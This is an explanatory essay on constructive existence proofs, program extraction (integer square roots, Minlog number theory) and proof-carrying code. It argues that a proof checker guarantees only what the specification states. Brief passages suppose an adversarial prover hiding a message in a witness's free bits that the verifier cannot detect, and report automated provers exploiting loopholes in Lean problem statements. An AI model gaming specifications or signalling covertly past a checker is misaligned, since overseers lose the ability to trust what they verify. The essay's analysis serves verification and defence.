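# Constructive Existence Proofs and the Unverified Properties of What They Produce

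## How a proof that something exists can hand over the thing itself

An existence proof is a proof that at least one object meets a stated condition. The object may be a number, such as a prime greater than a million, or something of practical use, such as a program that sorts every list or a circuit that adds. Mathematicians call an existence proof constructive when it contains a method for producing the object. Asking for a constructive proof that a sorting program exists is therefore a way of asking for a sorting program. Software called a proof assistant can check each step of the proof.

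The check covers only the stated condition and whatever follows from it. A program can be slow, or send a copy of every list to a third party, even if the proof that it sorts is correct. We can say fairly exactly how much such a proof guarantees and what determines the object's other properties.

The specification is the formal condition φ(x) that an object x must meet. An object that meets it is a witness, and the set of all witnesses is the witness set, W(φ). The prover is the person, program or AI system that searches for the proof. The verifier is the procedure that checks the finished proof and accepts or rejects it. Extraction is the mechanical step from a proof to a witness.

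### Getting an object out of a proof

Some existence proofs yield no object. For example, Dov Jarden published a short proof in 1953 that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. The number √2^√2 is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, it is the example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives √2² = 2, which is rational. The claim holds either way, but the proof doesn't show which of the two pairs of numbers is an example. A constructive proof supplies a specific pair, √2 and log₂9. Raising √2 to the power log₂9 gives 3, and log₂9 is irrational because otherwise some power of 9, an odd number, would equal some power of 2, an even one.

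Jarden's proof relies on the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false, whether or not anyone can tell which. Intuitionistic logic, the logic of constructive mathematics, is ordinary ("classical") logic without that law. It interprets logical words by what counts as a proof, a reading that Brouwer, Heyting and Kolmogorov worked out early in the twentieth century. A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A together with a proof of B. A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, labeled to show which. A proof of "A implies B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.

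These descriptions correspond exactly to descriptions of programs. *Propositions as Types*, a survey for computer scientists, traces the full correspondence to a manuscript that William Howard circulated in 1969. Each proposition corresponds to a type (a description of the kind of data a program returns), each proof of it corresponds to a program of that type, and simplifying the proof corresponds to running the program.

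Under this reading, a proof of ∃x φ(x), "there is an x such that φ(x)", is a pair consisting of an object t and a proof that t satisfies φ. A proof of ∀x∃y R(x,y), "for every x there is a y such that R(x,y)", is a program that takes any x and returns a suitable y. Different proofs of the same theorem can be quite different programs. According to *Existential Witness Extraction in Classical Realizability and via a Negative Translation* (Miquel, 2011), the simplest way to extract a witness is to simplify the proof as far as possible and read the witness off its final step.

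Logicians call this guarantee the existence property. A theory has it if, whenever the theory proves ∃x φ(x) with no other free variables, it also proves φ(t) for some term t, an expression that names a definite object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Logic* credits Stephen Kleene with proving in 1945 that Heyting arithmetic has this property. Heyting arithmetic is the theory of the natural numbers with the usual axioms, including induction, and intuitionistic logic. By a related rule, if Heyting arithmetic proves ∀x∃y R(x,y), then some computable function provably halts on every x and returns a y that satisfies R(x,y).

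The guarantee holds in principle, but even a constructive proof may take far too long to simplify to an actual number (Firoiu, 2020, *Extracting an existential witness*).

### Classical proofs yield witnesses too, for specifications a machine can test

Most mathematicians use classical logic, and a prover might well do the same. Witnesses can also be extracted from some classical proofs, so a client can't always avoid the matter by asking for a classical proof.

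Classical proofs do sometimes fail to yield anything. Miquel's example is the formula

∃x ((x = 1 and C) or (x = 0 and not C)),

where C is any statement at all. Classical logic proves it in a line, since C is either true or false. But extracting the witness would mean finding out which, and Miquel's suggestion for C was the Riemann hypothesis, open when he wrote.

The difficulty is that nobody has a mechanical way to test C. If φ is instead decidable, meaning that a procedure can settle whether φ(x) holds for each x, we can find a witness by testing 0, 1, 2 and so on until a number passes. The existence proof, classical or not, ensures that the search stops. Why3's *Standard Library index*, the documentation of a program verification tool, includes a construction of this kind. The search always returns the least witness, so the prover cannot choose a different one. It is also impractically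 slow when the object is as large as a program or a design.

Better methods use the proof itself. Peano arithmetic has the same axioms as Heyting arithmetic but classical logic, and for decidable R it proves no more statements of the form ∀x∃y R(x,y) than Heyting arithmetic does. Harvey Friedman found a short argument for this, which Miquel sets out for the claim that some x satisfies f(x) = 0. Wherever the classical proof uses "not A", that is, "A implies a contradiction", put "A implies R" in its place, where R is any formula one likes. With a few further adjustments of the same sort this turns the classical proof into an intuitionistic proof of

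(for all x, if f(x) = 0 then R) implies R.

We now take R to be the statement we want to prove, "there is a y with f(y) = 0". The part in brackets becomes "for all x, if f(x) = 0 then there is a y with f(y) = 0", which is trivially true. This leaves an intuitionistic proof that such a y exists, and we can use ordinary extraction to obtain y from it. The argument still works when f depends on a further variable, so it can yield programs as well as single numbers.

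Birolo (2013), in *A Witness Extraction Technique by Proof Normalization Based on Interactive Realizability*, calls this result well known and describes a trial-and-error method that is easier to picture. Where the proof splits into the cases "P holds of every number" and "P fails for some number", the procedure checks only the instances of P that the first case uses. If they all hold, they can often stand in for the general claim. If one fails, its number is the one the second case needs. With either method, the witness depends on the proof used.

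Extraction stops working when the specification contains a further, implicit "for all". Powell (2018), in *Sequential algorithms and the computational content of classical proofs*, gives the standard example: for every program u there is an x such that either x records a completed run of u on its own code, or no y does. This is easy to prove in classical logic. But a method for computing x from u would decide which programs halt, and no such method exists.

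Software specifications often have this shape. For example, "p sorts every list" covers infinitely many lists. A client can get around the difficulty by asking for both p and a formal proof that p sorts every list. Checking a proof takes finitely many steps, so the specification for the pair is decidable, even though the specification for p alone is not.

Powell warns that extracted programs carry a layer of syntax for every small logical step, and that it can be hard to see how they behave even when the proof is simple. One of the first programs extracted from a proof of Higman's lemma, a theorem about sequences of words, took up 12 megabytes. A client therefore cannot rely on reading the program to notice an unwelcome property.

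### The central argument

1. A client writes a specification φ(x) and asks for a proof of ∃x φ(x).
2. The prover returns a proof. If the proof is constructive, or if φ is decidable, extraction turns it into a witness t, and φ(t) holds.
3. The verifier accepts every correct proof. For any t in W(φ), a prover can prove φ(t) and conclude that something meets φ, and the verifier has no ground for refusing. Any member of W(φ) may therefore come out.
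4. Let ψ be some further property that the client cares about, and W(ψ) the set of objects that have it. Acceptance guarantees ψ exactly when W(φ) is contained in W(ψ), in other words when everything that meets φ also has ψ. One witness without ψ is enough to break the guarantee, because the prover may have delivered that one.
5. If some witnesses have ψ and others lack it, ψ is a side property. The prover's search settles whether the delivered object has it.

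In step 3, a prover can deliver a witness t only if φ(t) has a proof. When φ is decidable, this excludes no correct witness, because Heyting arithmetic proves every true statement of the form φ(t). For other specifications, some correct witnesses may lack a proof, and the containment in step 4 then applies only to those that have one.

The argument does not depend on the quality of the verifier. Steps 3 to 5 still hold if the verifier is flawless, and checking the proof again gives no information about ψ.

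A toy case makes the quantities visible. Let the claim be that there is a number from 0 to 255 divisible by 5. It has 52 witnesses, and they divide evenly according to their last two binary digits:

| Last two binary digits | Witnesses | How many |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 20, 40, …, 240 | 13 |
| 01 | 5, 25, 45, …, 245 | 13 |
| 10 | 10, 30, 50, …, 250 | 13 |
| 11 | 15, 35, 55, …, 255 | 13 |

Some properties follow from the proof. Every witness ends in 0 or 5 when written in decimal, so a client who cares about that has a guarantee. But the prover can set the last two binary digits to anything, and could use them to pass a two-bit message to whoever reads the number. A verifier that only checks divisibility by 5 would not detect the message.

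It takes eight binary digits, or bits, to pick out one number from 256. Narrowing 256 candidates to 52 accounts for about 2.3 of those bits, and the prover supplies the other 5.7. If the client also requires the number to be divisible by 4, the last two digits must be 00, but 13 witnesses remain and the prover still controls about 3.7 bits. For objects the size of a program, the witness set can be vastly larger, and the prover can control far more bits.

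### In what sense a verifier becomes an optimizer

Rewarding whatever passes the verifier causes things that meet its specification to appear, but the verifier is not an optimizer as *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines the word. The paper reserves "optimizer" for a system that searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A verifier only answers yes or no to one finished proof, without generating or comparing alternatives. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, where the optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs for one that keeps water in, not the cap itself.

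The objection is right about the checker alone, but not about a search loop that uses the checker as its test. *Selection vs Control*, an essay written partly in answer to that definition, treats a filter that accepts some things and rejects others as the most basic form of selection, with little power because it acts only once. A search loop gains power by applying the filter repeatedly, as natural selection does.

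Leonid Levin showed that for any search problem there is an algorithm whose running time is within a constant factor of the best possible. *On Optimal Inverters* explains that the construction applies to problems whose solutions a machine can verify, and that it runs all the candidate algorithms in parallel. With a different verifier, it solves a different problem. The constant doubles with every extra bit in the length of the best program, so nobody would use the scheme in this form, but it shows that a checker and indiscriminate trying are enough, in principle, to find a solution.

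More practical loops are now common. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, study systems in which a generator proposes candidates, a verifier scores them, and the process stops when one looks good enough. Their examples include theorem proving with a proof checker. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) examines how to find an answer that a final verifier certifies, for instance by checking a proof, using as few resources as possible when each call to the verifier uses many.

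Such a loop optimizes for acceptance, which with a sound verifier means membership of W(φ). Which member it finds depends on how it searches. In the toy case, with the same verifier, a loop that counts up from 0 stops immediately at 0, whose last two binary digits are 00, while a loop that counts down from 255 stops immediately at 255, whose last two are 11.

Hegazy and colleagues mainly study a harder situation, in which the verifier stands in for a more reliable test that takes more resources to run. In their protein-design benchmark, the verifier is a fast structure-prediction program, and a more computationally demanding one, AlphaFold 3, gives the final verdict. A generator that adapts to the verifier's past outputs can find its weak points, so false acceptances may accumulate even if the verifier is reliable on isolated queries. A sound proof checker has no such weak points with respect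 to φ. But φ is often itself a stand-in for what the client wanted, which the loop cannot query.

### Three ways for an accepted object to disappoint

A client who receives a certified object and regrets it may have met with any of three failures. They call for different remedies.

A specification can be true but loose. The client wants everything it requires, and the delivered object meets it, but the witness set also contains objects the client would have rejected. The free binary digits are a failure of this kind if the client cares about them. The client can fix this by adding requirements, provided they can think of the missing ones and state them formally.

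A specification can also state the wrong condition. If the client means "5 divides x" but writes "x divides 5", the witnesses are 1 and 5, and a prover who returns 1 has made no mistake. Adding requirements does not correct a misstated condition. Someone has to check the formula against what the client meant, for example by trying it on cases where the right answer is known.

The checker or the model it relies on can also be wrong, and then the object in use may fail even the condition that the client wrote. A faulty division routine might accept 7. Or the proof might be correct about 255, but the machine that stores the result has room for only seven binary digits and keeps 127, which is not divisible by 5.

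These failures have occurred in real verified systems. A 2017 paper by Fonseca and colleagues reports 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run across several machines), many with serious effects such as crashed servers and wrong results, according to the abstract that Jones (2017) posted to a mailing list in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of MIT lecture notes that discusses the paper, points out that a specification may guarantee too little or too much, and that the verifier and the operating system are themselves unverified software.

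In a reply, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017) reported that the bugs were in the specifications, in the auxiliary tools and in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the rest of the machine. More than eight months of work found none in the verified protocols. This is evidence for the proofs' reliability, and it suggests that one should look for bugs in the parts the proofs do not cover.

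### Neutral and adversarial selection

The central argument leaves open why a prover delivers one witness rather than another. Selection is neutral about a side property if the prover ignores that property when choosing a witness, and adversarial if the prover chooses the witness in order to obtain it. A prover can be neutral about one side property and adversarial about another.

The difference between a neutral and an adversarial prover matters most for rare properties. Suppose a fraction b of the witnesses have some property that the client would hate. A neutral prover that picks uniformly at random delivers one of them with probability b, and if b is one in a billion, the client can reasonably stop worrying. An adversarial prover delivers one every time, provided that b is not zero and that the prover can find such a witness and prove that it meets φ. In the toy case, a neutral prover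 delivers 255 with probability 1/52, while an adversarial prover that wants 255 always delivers it. A thousand harmless witnesses are therefore good evidence about a prover that picks at random, but much weaker evidence about one that may be waiting for the right occasion to deliver a harmful witness.

A neutral search can still favor some objects over others. The loop that counts up from 0 takes no account of binary digits, yet it returns 00 every time. Neutrality also protects against some of the three failures better than others. A flaw in the checker makes acceptance easier to obtain, so a loop that optimizes for acceptance may well find the flaw without anyone intending it. A side property under a loose specification doesn't affect acceptance, so a neutral search favors it only if objects with that property are easier to find, as they sometimes are. For example, a slow program may be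 simpler to write and prove correct than a fast one, in which case a prover that ignores speed will keep producing slow programs.

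## Three proofs that integer square roots exist, and the programs they yield

The integer square root of a number n is the largest whole number r whose square is at most n. For 30 it is 5, because 5² = 25 and 6² = 36. Every n has such a root:

∀n ∃r (r² ≤ n and n < (r+1)²),

where n and r stand for whole numbers from 0 up. Each n also has only one. Any number larger than r is at least r+1, so its square is at least (r+1)², which exceeds n. A prover asked for a multiple of 5 below 256 had 52 to choose from, but here the specification fixes every output.

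Whoever writes the proof can still choose how the program computes the output. Kreitz's *Derivation of a Fast Integer Square Root Algorithm* uses Nuprl, a proof assistant that extracts programs from constructive proofs, to prove this theorem in three ways and obtain a program from each proof.

### Three ways to do the induction

The first proof goes by ordinary induction on n. For n = 0, take r = 0. For the step, suppose that r is the root of n−1. If (r+1)² ≤ n, then r+1 is the root of n, and otherwise r still is. In the extracted program the induction becomes recursion, meaning that the program calls itself on a smaller input, and the case distinction becomes a test:

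```
sqrt(n) = 0                          if n = 0
          otherwise let r = sqrt(n−1) in
          r+1 if (r+1)² ≤ n, else r
```

Given 30, the program goes down to 0 and back up. On the way up, the root rises to 1 at n = 1, 2 at 4, 3 at 9, 4 at 16 and 5 at 25, then stays at 5. Only five of the thirty tests change the root.

Most people would instead try 0, 1, 2 and so on until the next square is too big. To get this search out of a proof, Kreitz introduces a current candidate k and proves that if k² ≤ n, then n has a root r ≥ k. Ordinary induction on k doesn't work, because it would derive the claim for k from the claim for k−1, while the search moves from k to k+1. Kreitz therefore does the induction on j = n−k, which shrinks as k grows. When j = 0, k equals n, and n² ≤ n holds only for 0 and 1, which are their own roots. In the step, if n < (k+1)², then k is the root. If not, the induction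 hypothesis supplies a root that is at least k+1, and this root serves for k as well. Written in terms of k, and without a separate check for the base case, the program is

```
search(k) = k if n < (k+1)², else search(k+1)
sqrt(n)   = search(0)
```

For 30 it makes six tests, with k running from 0 to 5.

The third proof derives the claim for n from the claim for n÷4, where ÷ is division without remainder. Suppose that r is the root of n÷4, so that r² ≤ n÷4 < (r+1)². Multiplying through by 4 gives (2r)² ≤ n < (2r+2)². The root of n must then be 2r or 2r+1, and one test settles which:

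```
sqrt(n) = 0                          if n = 0
          otherwise let r = sqrt(n÷4) in
          2r+1 if (2r+1)² ≤ n, else 2r
```

Given 30, this program calls itself on 7, then 1, then 0. The root of 0 is 0. For 1, the test 1² ≤ 1 succeeds, so the root is 1. For 7, the test 3² ≤ 7 fails, so the root is 2. For 30, the test 5² ≤ 30 succeeds, so the root is 5.

| Proof | Tests for n = 30 | Tests for n = 1,000,000 |
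|---|---|---|
| Induction from n−1 to n | 30 | 1,000,000 |
| Bounded search | 6 | 1,001 |
| Induction from n÷4 to n | 3 | 10 |

The proofs that yield the slowest and fastest programs look almost alike. Kreitz got from one to the other by citing a different induction theorem and replacing r with 2r in the instructions to Nuprl. Kreitz adds that known proof strategies can construct all three proofs automatically, so a machine could easily end up choosing between them.

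All three proofs pass the check, and the check does not depend on which induction the prover used. *A cost-aware logical framework* (Niu, Sterling and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a program's extensional properties, which concern what outputs it gives for which inputs, from its intensional properties, which concern how it computes them, for instance how much time or memory it takes. Insertion sort and merge sort are extensionally equal, since they return the same sorted list, but merge sort makes far fewer comparisons on long lists. Kreitz's specification is purely extensional, and it allows only one output for each input. Its witness set therefore has one member if we count functions, but if we count programs it has infinitely many, and running time is a side property.

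### What extraction keeps and what it throws away

Kreitz's proofs also contain a fair amount of algebra, such as the step from n÷4 to n, but none of it appears in the programs above. Whether the algebra appears depends on how the proof assistant interprets ∃, and Nuprl offers two interpretations. Under the first, the extracted program returns a pair, the root and a proof that it is the root, and has to build a new proof at every recursive call. Under the second, the theorem describes the set of numbers r that satisfy φ, and Nuprl drops the proof during extraction. The version in the Nuprl book, *Example from Elementary Number Theory*, uses the first interpretation and then takes the first element of the pair. Its program also takes a proof that the input is not negative as an argument, and the book supplies a dummy term because the computation never uses that proof.

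*From Coinductive Proofs to Exact Real Arithmetic* (Berger, 2011) shows which parts of a theorem affect the output in one system of program extraction. An equation such as 2(y+1) = 2y+2 leaves nothing to compute, and only its truth matters. But a proof of "x = 2y or x = 2y+1" has to settle which side holds. From a proof that every natural number x satisfies this for some y, Berger extracts a program that returns one bit, for even or odd. Rewording the theorem to state also that y is a natural number makes the program return y too.

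Two proofs that differ only in the parts discarded during extraction give the same program. A prover can shape the program only through the proof's inductions, case distinctions and witnesses, which are the parts that compute. *Extraction of Efficient Programs* (2019) presents a method in which the user decides which proof rules have computational content. This gives the user as much control over the program's efficiency as writing it by hand and then proving it correct.

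It is easy to keep the wrong parts of a proof when extracting a program. Cruz-Filipe and Letouzey (2005), in *A Large-Scale Experiment in Executing Extracted Programs*, ran programs extracted from a large library of mathematics in the proof assistant Coq. One of them computed the number e by adding up fractions of the form 1/k!. The sixth approximation took a few seconds, but the seventh had not appeared after more than an hour. To divide by k!, the program needed a proof that k! is not zero. Extraction had kept this proof, so the program computed it, which meant recomputing the factorial.

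### Unary and binary numbers in Minlog

The same program was also handicapped by computing factorials in unary, which builds 5 by applying a "successor" operation to 0 five times. Binary notation is far shorter, but it changes the proofs. Induction then goes from p to 2p and 2p+1, much as in Kreitz's third proof, rather than from n to n+1.

*Verified Program Extraction in Number Theory* (Wiesnet 2025, revised 2026) develops elementary number theory in both unary and binary notation. Wiesnet worked in Minlog, a proof assistant from Munich designed for program extraction, and exported the programs to Haskell. Unary proofs are simpler because binary ones must treat two cases at every step. Most proof assistants' libraries use unary numbers, which Wiesnet takes as a sign that their developers have cared more about correctness than speed.

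Wiesnet's unary program for the greatest common divisor repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so it needs n+1 calls for the pair n and 1. If n has 100 digits, the program will never finish in practice. Minlog's export turns unary and binary numbers into the same Haskell type, so the exported programs differ mainly in their pattern of recursion.

Binary notation alone doesn't make a program fast. In Wiesnet's timings, all for programs on binary numbers, Euclid's algorithm with division took 242.94 seconds for two numbers of 5,000 decimal digits. Stein's algorithm, which suits binary numbers because it only halves and subtracts, took 0.34 seconds for 10,000 digits.

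Two of the programs compute integer square roots. The first fixes the binary digits of the root from the top down by repeated bisection. The second is essentially Kreitz's third program, since removing two binary digits from a number divides it by 4. On inputs of 40,000 decimal digits, the first took 8.69 seconds and the second 4.66. But the second cannot run any of its tests until it has taken the whole input apart, which uses an enormous amount of memory. At 100,000 digits the operating system killed it every time, whereas the bisection program handled 200,000 digits in 375.22 seconds. Minlog contains a correct proof that the two functions are equal on every input, but for 100,000-digit numbers it still matters a great deal which program is used.

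Sometimes each program is faster on different inputs. Wiesnet extracted a factoring program from a proof that every number has a prime factorization, and it in effect tries divisors from smallest to largest. A second program came from a proof that every number above 1 is either prime or a product of two smaller numbers. This proof uses a method of Fermat's that starts near the square root of the number being factored. The second program took 0.01 seconds to factor the product of the primes 299,686,303,457 and 299,686,303,459, which is far too large for trial division. But it took 101.20 seconds to establish that 89,917 is prime, while the first program took 0.06 seconds.

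When the specification allows more than one output, the choice of proof also affects which one the program returns. By Bézout's identity, the greatest common divisor of two numbers can be added to a multiple of one to give a multiple of the other. Many pairs of multipliers work. Wiesnet proved the theorem twice, once based on Stein's algorithm and once on Euclid's. For inputs of up to 1,000 digits, the program from the first proof returned multipliers with more than 4.6 million digits between them. The program from the second took about half the time and returned much shorter multipliers.

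### Correct programs that never finish

*Improving the Efficiency of Nuprl Proofs* (Nogin, 1997) examines a library of theorems about automata, which are simple abstract machines. The library's developers had not considered efficiency when they first wrote the proofs, and the proofs that came most naturally to them happened to yield slow programs. In one lemma, each step of the induction defined a new function that called the previous one twice, so the work doubled with every step. The program extracted from the library's main theorem took about 24 hours on a small automaton. Nogin wrote new proofs of the lemmas responsible, without changing the extractor, and the new program took about 40 seconds on the same computer.

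Cruz-Filipe and Letouzey extracted a program from a proof that every non-constant polynomial has a complex root. They ran it on x² − 2, and after a week it had not finished. They traced much of the problem to a subroutine for square roots, which came from a very general theorem about continuous functions. A program can't always tell whether a real number is exactly zero, so at each step the general proof first has to find a point where the function is certainly not zero. The subroutine took over 52 hours to compute the first useful approximation to √2. The program from a proof restricted to increasing functions, which is all that square roots need, computed the second approximation in just over 16 seconds.

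Firoiu described the extreme case on a discussion board about getting AI to solve olympiad problems in the proof assistant Lean. Suppose the problem is to find the smallest integer N with some property that a machine can test. A prover can submit the plain search through 0, 1, 2 and so on, with a proof that it stops, and as a constructive proof this is flawless. But if N has 40 digits, a computer that makes a billion tests a second would need more than a trillion times the age of the universe to reach it. Firoiu wanted the prover to write down the digits of N, and pointed out that the existence statement cannot tell such an answer from a brute-force search. (Firoiu's own remedy was to question the prover about N one bit at a time.)

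The difficulty persists in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems stated in Lean. Each problem has two blanks, one for the answer and one for the proof. Lean can check that the answer leads to a valid proof, but someone still has to judge whether the answer is meaningful. The documentation gives the example of answering the question "which natural numbers satisfy P?" with "the set of natural numbers that satisfy P". According to *Sage* (2026), automated provers often exploit such loopholes. If a yes-or-no question is stated in Lean as "there is such an n, or there is not", the law of excluded middle proves the statement in one step, without determining which is true.

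One defense is to restrict the form of the answer. *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (2025) accepts an answer only if every constant in it comes from a permitted list. A list with no search operator, and nothing to build one from, would exclude Firoiu's program. It would also exclude any good answer that needs a constant the client left out.

### Putting the cost into the specification

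A more direct reply is that a client who cares about speed should include it in the specification. The client could require a square root program to make no more tests than n has binary digits. The number 30 has five (11110), so Kreitz's first two programs fail, with thirty and six tests. The third passes for every n, because each test uses up two digits. Similarly, in Firoiu's problem, once the specification limits the number of steps, a prover has to find N or at least a quick way to compute it.

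Stating such a limit requires a suitable language. In ordinary type theory, no function can return the number of steps an expression takes to evaluate, because 2+3 and 5 are equal and a function must give equal results for equal inputs. Niu and colleagues therefore make cost part of the program. In their framework, calf, the expression stepᶜ(e) means "record c units of cost, then run e". A computation has cost c if it equals c units of recorded cost followed by a finished value. A function with a cost guarantee is a function f paired with a proof that f(a) has cost c(a) for every input a. The framework also ensures that the recorded cost cannot influence the output. *Canonicity for Cost-Aware Logical Framework via Synthetic Tait Computability* (2025) compares recording a cost to printing.

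Niu and colleagues used this approach to prove bounds for Euclid's algorithm and merge sort, with a proof assistant checking every step. *Decalf* (2023) extends it to inequalities, where e ≤ e′ means that the two programs behave alike and e uses no more resources than e′. *Cost-Aware Type Theory* (2020) has a similar aim, and constructs a program together with a specification that covers its resource use. An older option is to leave the specification alone and analyze the program after extraction. *Automated complexity analysis of Nuprl extracted programs* (Benzinger, 2001) describes a tool that works out the running time of programs extracted by Nuprl. A client could use the tool to reject a slow program, but it doesn't help produce a faster one.

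Either way, someone has to decide what to count. Niu and colleagues count comparisons when they analyze sorting. A limit on the number of tests would have allowed Wiesnet's faster square root program, which runs out of memory. The client also has to know which operations need to be fast. Niu and colleagues imagine two clients who want a data structure for graphs. One needs edge insertion and lookup to be reasonably quick, while the other needs constant-time lookup and hardly cares about insertion, so they should get different structures. The prover has more work too, since it must also prove the bound, which is impossible if the client has set the bound too low.

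Even a proved bound is in abstract units, and how many seconds a unit takes depends on the compiler and the machine. Niu and colleagues show that calf never equates two computations that take different numbers of steps, which they regard as a start toward a theorem about the resources used in actually running them. The exact running time can also vary with the input while staying within an upper bound, and if the input is a secret key, that variation can reveal it.

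## Proof-carrying code and what its safety policy leaves out

A client may also leave a specification loose on purpose. The kernel, the core of an operating system, can access all of a computer's memory, and some applications run much faster if they can install a little of their own code in the kernel. A network monitor, for instance, may install a packet filter, a short routine that decides whether the monitor should receive each incoming network packet. A faulty or malicious filter in the kernel could overwrite anything in memory. The kernel's designers don't much care which packets an application receives, but they need to know that its filter will not damage the machine.

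Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that whoever supplies such code should also supply a proof that it is safe. They called the combination proof-carrying code. The kernel checks the proof once and then runs the code at full speed, without monitoring it. In the central argument's terms, the supplier is the prover, the kernel is the verifier, and the machine code is the witness. The supplier hands over the witness along with the proof, so the kernel does not have to extract it.

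### From policy to proof

The kernel's designers first publish a safety policy, which has three parts. The precondition describes the state of the machine when the kernel calls the code, such as which register holds which address. The verification-condition generator is a procedure that reads machine code and produces a formula called the safety predicate. If the predicate is true, the code does nothing forbidden. The axioms are the rules of logic and arithmetic that a proof may use. The designers can also add a postcondition, which must hold when the code finishes.

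Necula and Lee define what is forbidden using an idealized version of a real processor, the DEC Alpha. This machine tests rd(a), "a is safe to read", before it reads from address a, and wr(a) before it writes there. If a test fails, the machine stops. Necula and Lee proved that if a program's safety predicate has a proof and its precondition holds at the start, no test ever fails. The real Alpha, which makes no such tests, therefore behaves the same way when it runs that program.

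The supplier computes the safety predicate, proves it, and sends the code and the proof. The kernel recomputes the predicate from the code it receives, then checks that the proof is valid for that predicate. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C.

### One entry in a kernel table

In their main example, a kernel keeps a table with one entry per user process. Each entry has two words of memory, a tag and a data word. The kernel lets a process install code that works on its own entry, and calls that code with the address of the tag in register r0. The code may read both words, but it may write the data word only if the tag is not zero, and it may not touch the rest of the table. The precondition puts this into symbols:

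r0 mod 2⁶⁴ = r0, and rd(r0), and rd(r0 + 8), and (mem(r0) ≠ 0 implies wr(r0 + 8)).

Here mem(r0) is the content of memory at address r0, and the data word is 8 bytes after that address. The first clause means that r0 holds a proper 64-bit value. The postcondition is "true", a formula that holds in every state, so the policy requires nothing of the result.

Necula and Lee's sample program adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it. In simplified notation:

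```
1  r1 := r0 + 8           address of the data word
2  r0 := mem(r0 + 8)      the data word
3  r2 := mem(r1 − 8)      the tag
4  r0 := r0 + 1
5  if r2 = 0, go to 7
6  mem(r1) := r0          write the data word back
7  return
```

The generator works backward from line 7, where it starts with the postcondition, "true". Line 6 writes to r1, which adds the requirement wr(r1). Line 5 weakens this to "r2 ≠ 0 implies wr(r1)", since the program skips the write when the tag is zero. Line 4 changes only r0, which does not occur in the formula so far, so it leaves no trace. Lines 3 and 2 each add a requirement that an address be readable, and line 1 replaces r1 by r0 + 8. The safety predicate is then that, for every r0 and every state of memory, the precondition implies

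rd(r0 + 8), and rd(r0 + 8 − 8), and (mem(r0 + 8 − 8) ≠ 0 implies wr(r0 + 8)).

The supplier proves it by showing that r0 + 8 − 8 equals r0 and then deriving each requirement directly from the precondition. The equation depends on the opening clause about 64-bit values, because addition on the Alpha wraps around. The checker validated the proof in 1.4 milliseconds.

If a programmer deletes line 5, the program always writes. The predicate then requires wr(r0 + 8) whatever the tag is, and the precondition doesn't guarantee that, so no proof exists. If the programmer instead changes line 4 to add 1,000, the predicate stays the same because nothing in it comes from line 4, and the old proof is still valid.

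### The packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on four packet filters, which they wrote by hand in Alpha assembly language. Their policy lets a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. The filter can jump only forward, so it can't loop forever. The postcondition is again "true".

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|
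| All IP packets | 8 | 0.78 ms |
| IP packets from a given network | 15 | 1.07 ms |
| IP or ARP packets between two given networks | 47 | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for a given port | 28 | 1.71 ms |

They then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy university network, along with equivalent filters built in three other ways. The Berkeley Packet Filter, the standard method at the time, interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs. It was about 10 times slower than the proof-carrying filters. The proof-carrying filters also ran about 25% faster than filters using software fault isolation, which inserts extra checks into the machine code. Filters written in the safe part of the language Modula-3 were also slower than the proof-carrying ones.

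Checking the proof takes 1 to 3 milliseconds at the start, but the code then runs faster. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the checking time after 1,200 packets compared with the Berkeley filter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with fault isolation. At the network's average of about 1,000 packets a second, 28,000 packets arrive in under half a minute.

The comparison with fault isolation best shows the overhead of run-time checks, because Necula and Lee inserted the checks into the same hand-written code. The other two comparisons also reflect the difference between hand-tuned assembly and an interpreter or a compiler. The proofs for the filters were easy to produce, since Necula and Lee's simple theorem prover took only 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it did not get stuck. Loops were harder, and for a 39-instruction checksum routine they had to hand-write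 the loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A filter could put the code for "reject" into r0 and return. It would read and write no memory, so its safety predicate would be "the precondition implies true", which has a one-line proof. The kernel will accept this filter, although it rejects every packet, and will also accept a TCP filter that looks for the wrong port.

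Necula's 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code* applies the scheme to a function that adds up the integers in a list. The postcondition requires only that the result be an integer, so a function that always returns 0 meets it. In a later textbook chapter, also called *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula states that the policy for a similar function places no constraint on integer results, because any value can serve as an integer.

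Necula and Lee also acknowledge that the kernel may run altered code. If someone changes the code or the proof on the way to the kernel, the proof will usually no longer fit the code. But sometimes it still fits, as with the change to line 4 above, or the attacker supplies a new proof to match the new code. The kernel then runs the altered code, which still obeys the policy. In their words, any alteration is "either detected or harmless". An undetected alteration is harmless to the kernel, but perhaps not to the user. For example, an attacker could replace a network monitor's filter with one that obeys the policy but rejects every packet, so the monitor would receive nothing.

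In *The Weird Machines in Proof-Carrying Code*, Vanegue (2014) uses the term "proof aliasing" for cases where two programs satisfy the same safety proof, and warns against the widespread belief that proof-carrying code protects a program's integrity. Vanegue's ideal system would allow exactly one program per proof, but it would also rule out harmless changes such as optimizations, so Vanegue recommends using cryptographic signatures alongside the proofs. Necula and Lee had pointed out that a signature shows only where code came from, and that people can sign unsafe code as easily as safe code. It makes sense to use both methods because they guard against different things.

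The proof also doesn't cover features of the processor that the idealized machine lacks. Necula and Lee left out the pipeline, the cache, timing and interrupts because a complete description of the Alpha would be extremely complex and hard to trust, and proving memory safety doesn't require one. A program with a valid safety proof can therefore still reveal information through its timing.

### Richer policies and a misleading one

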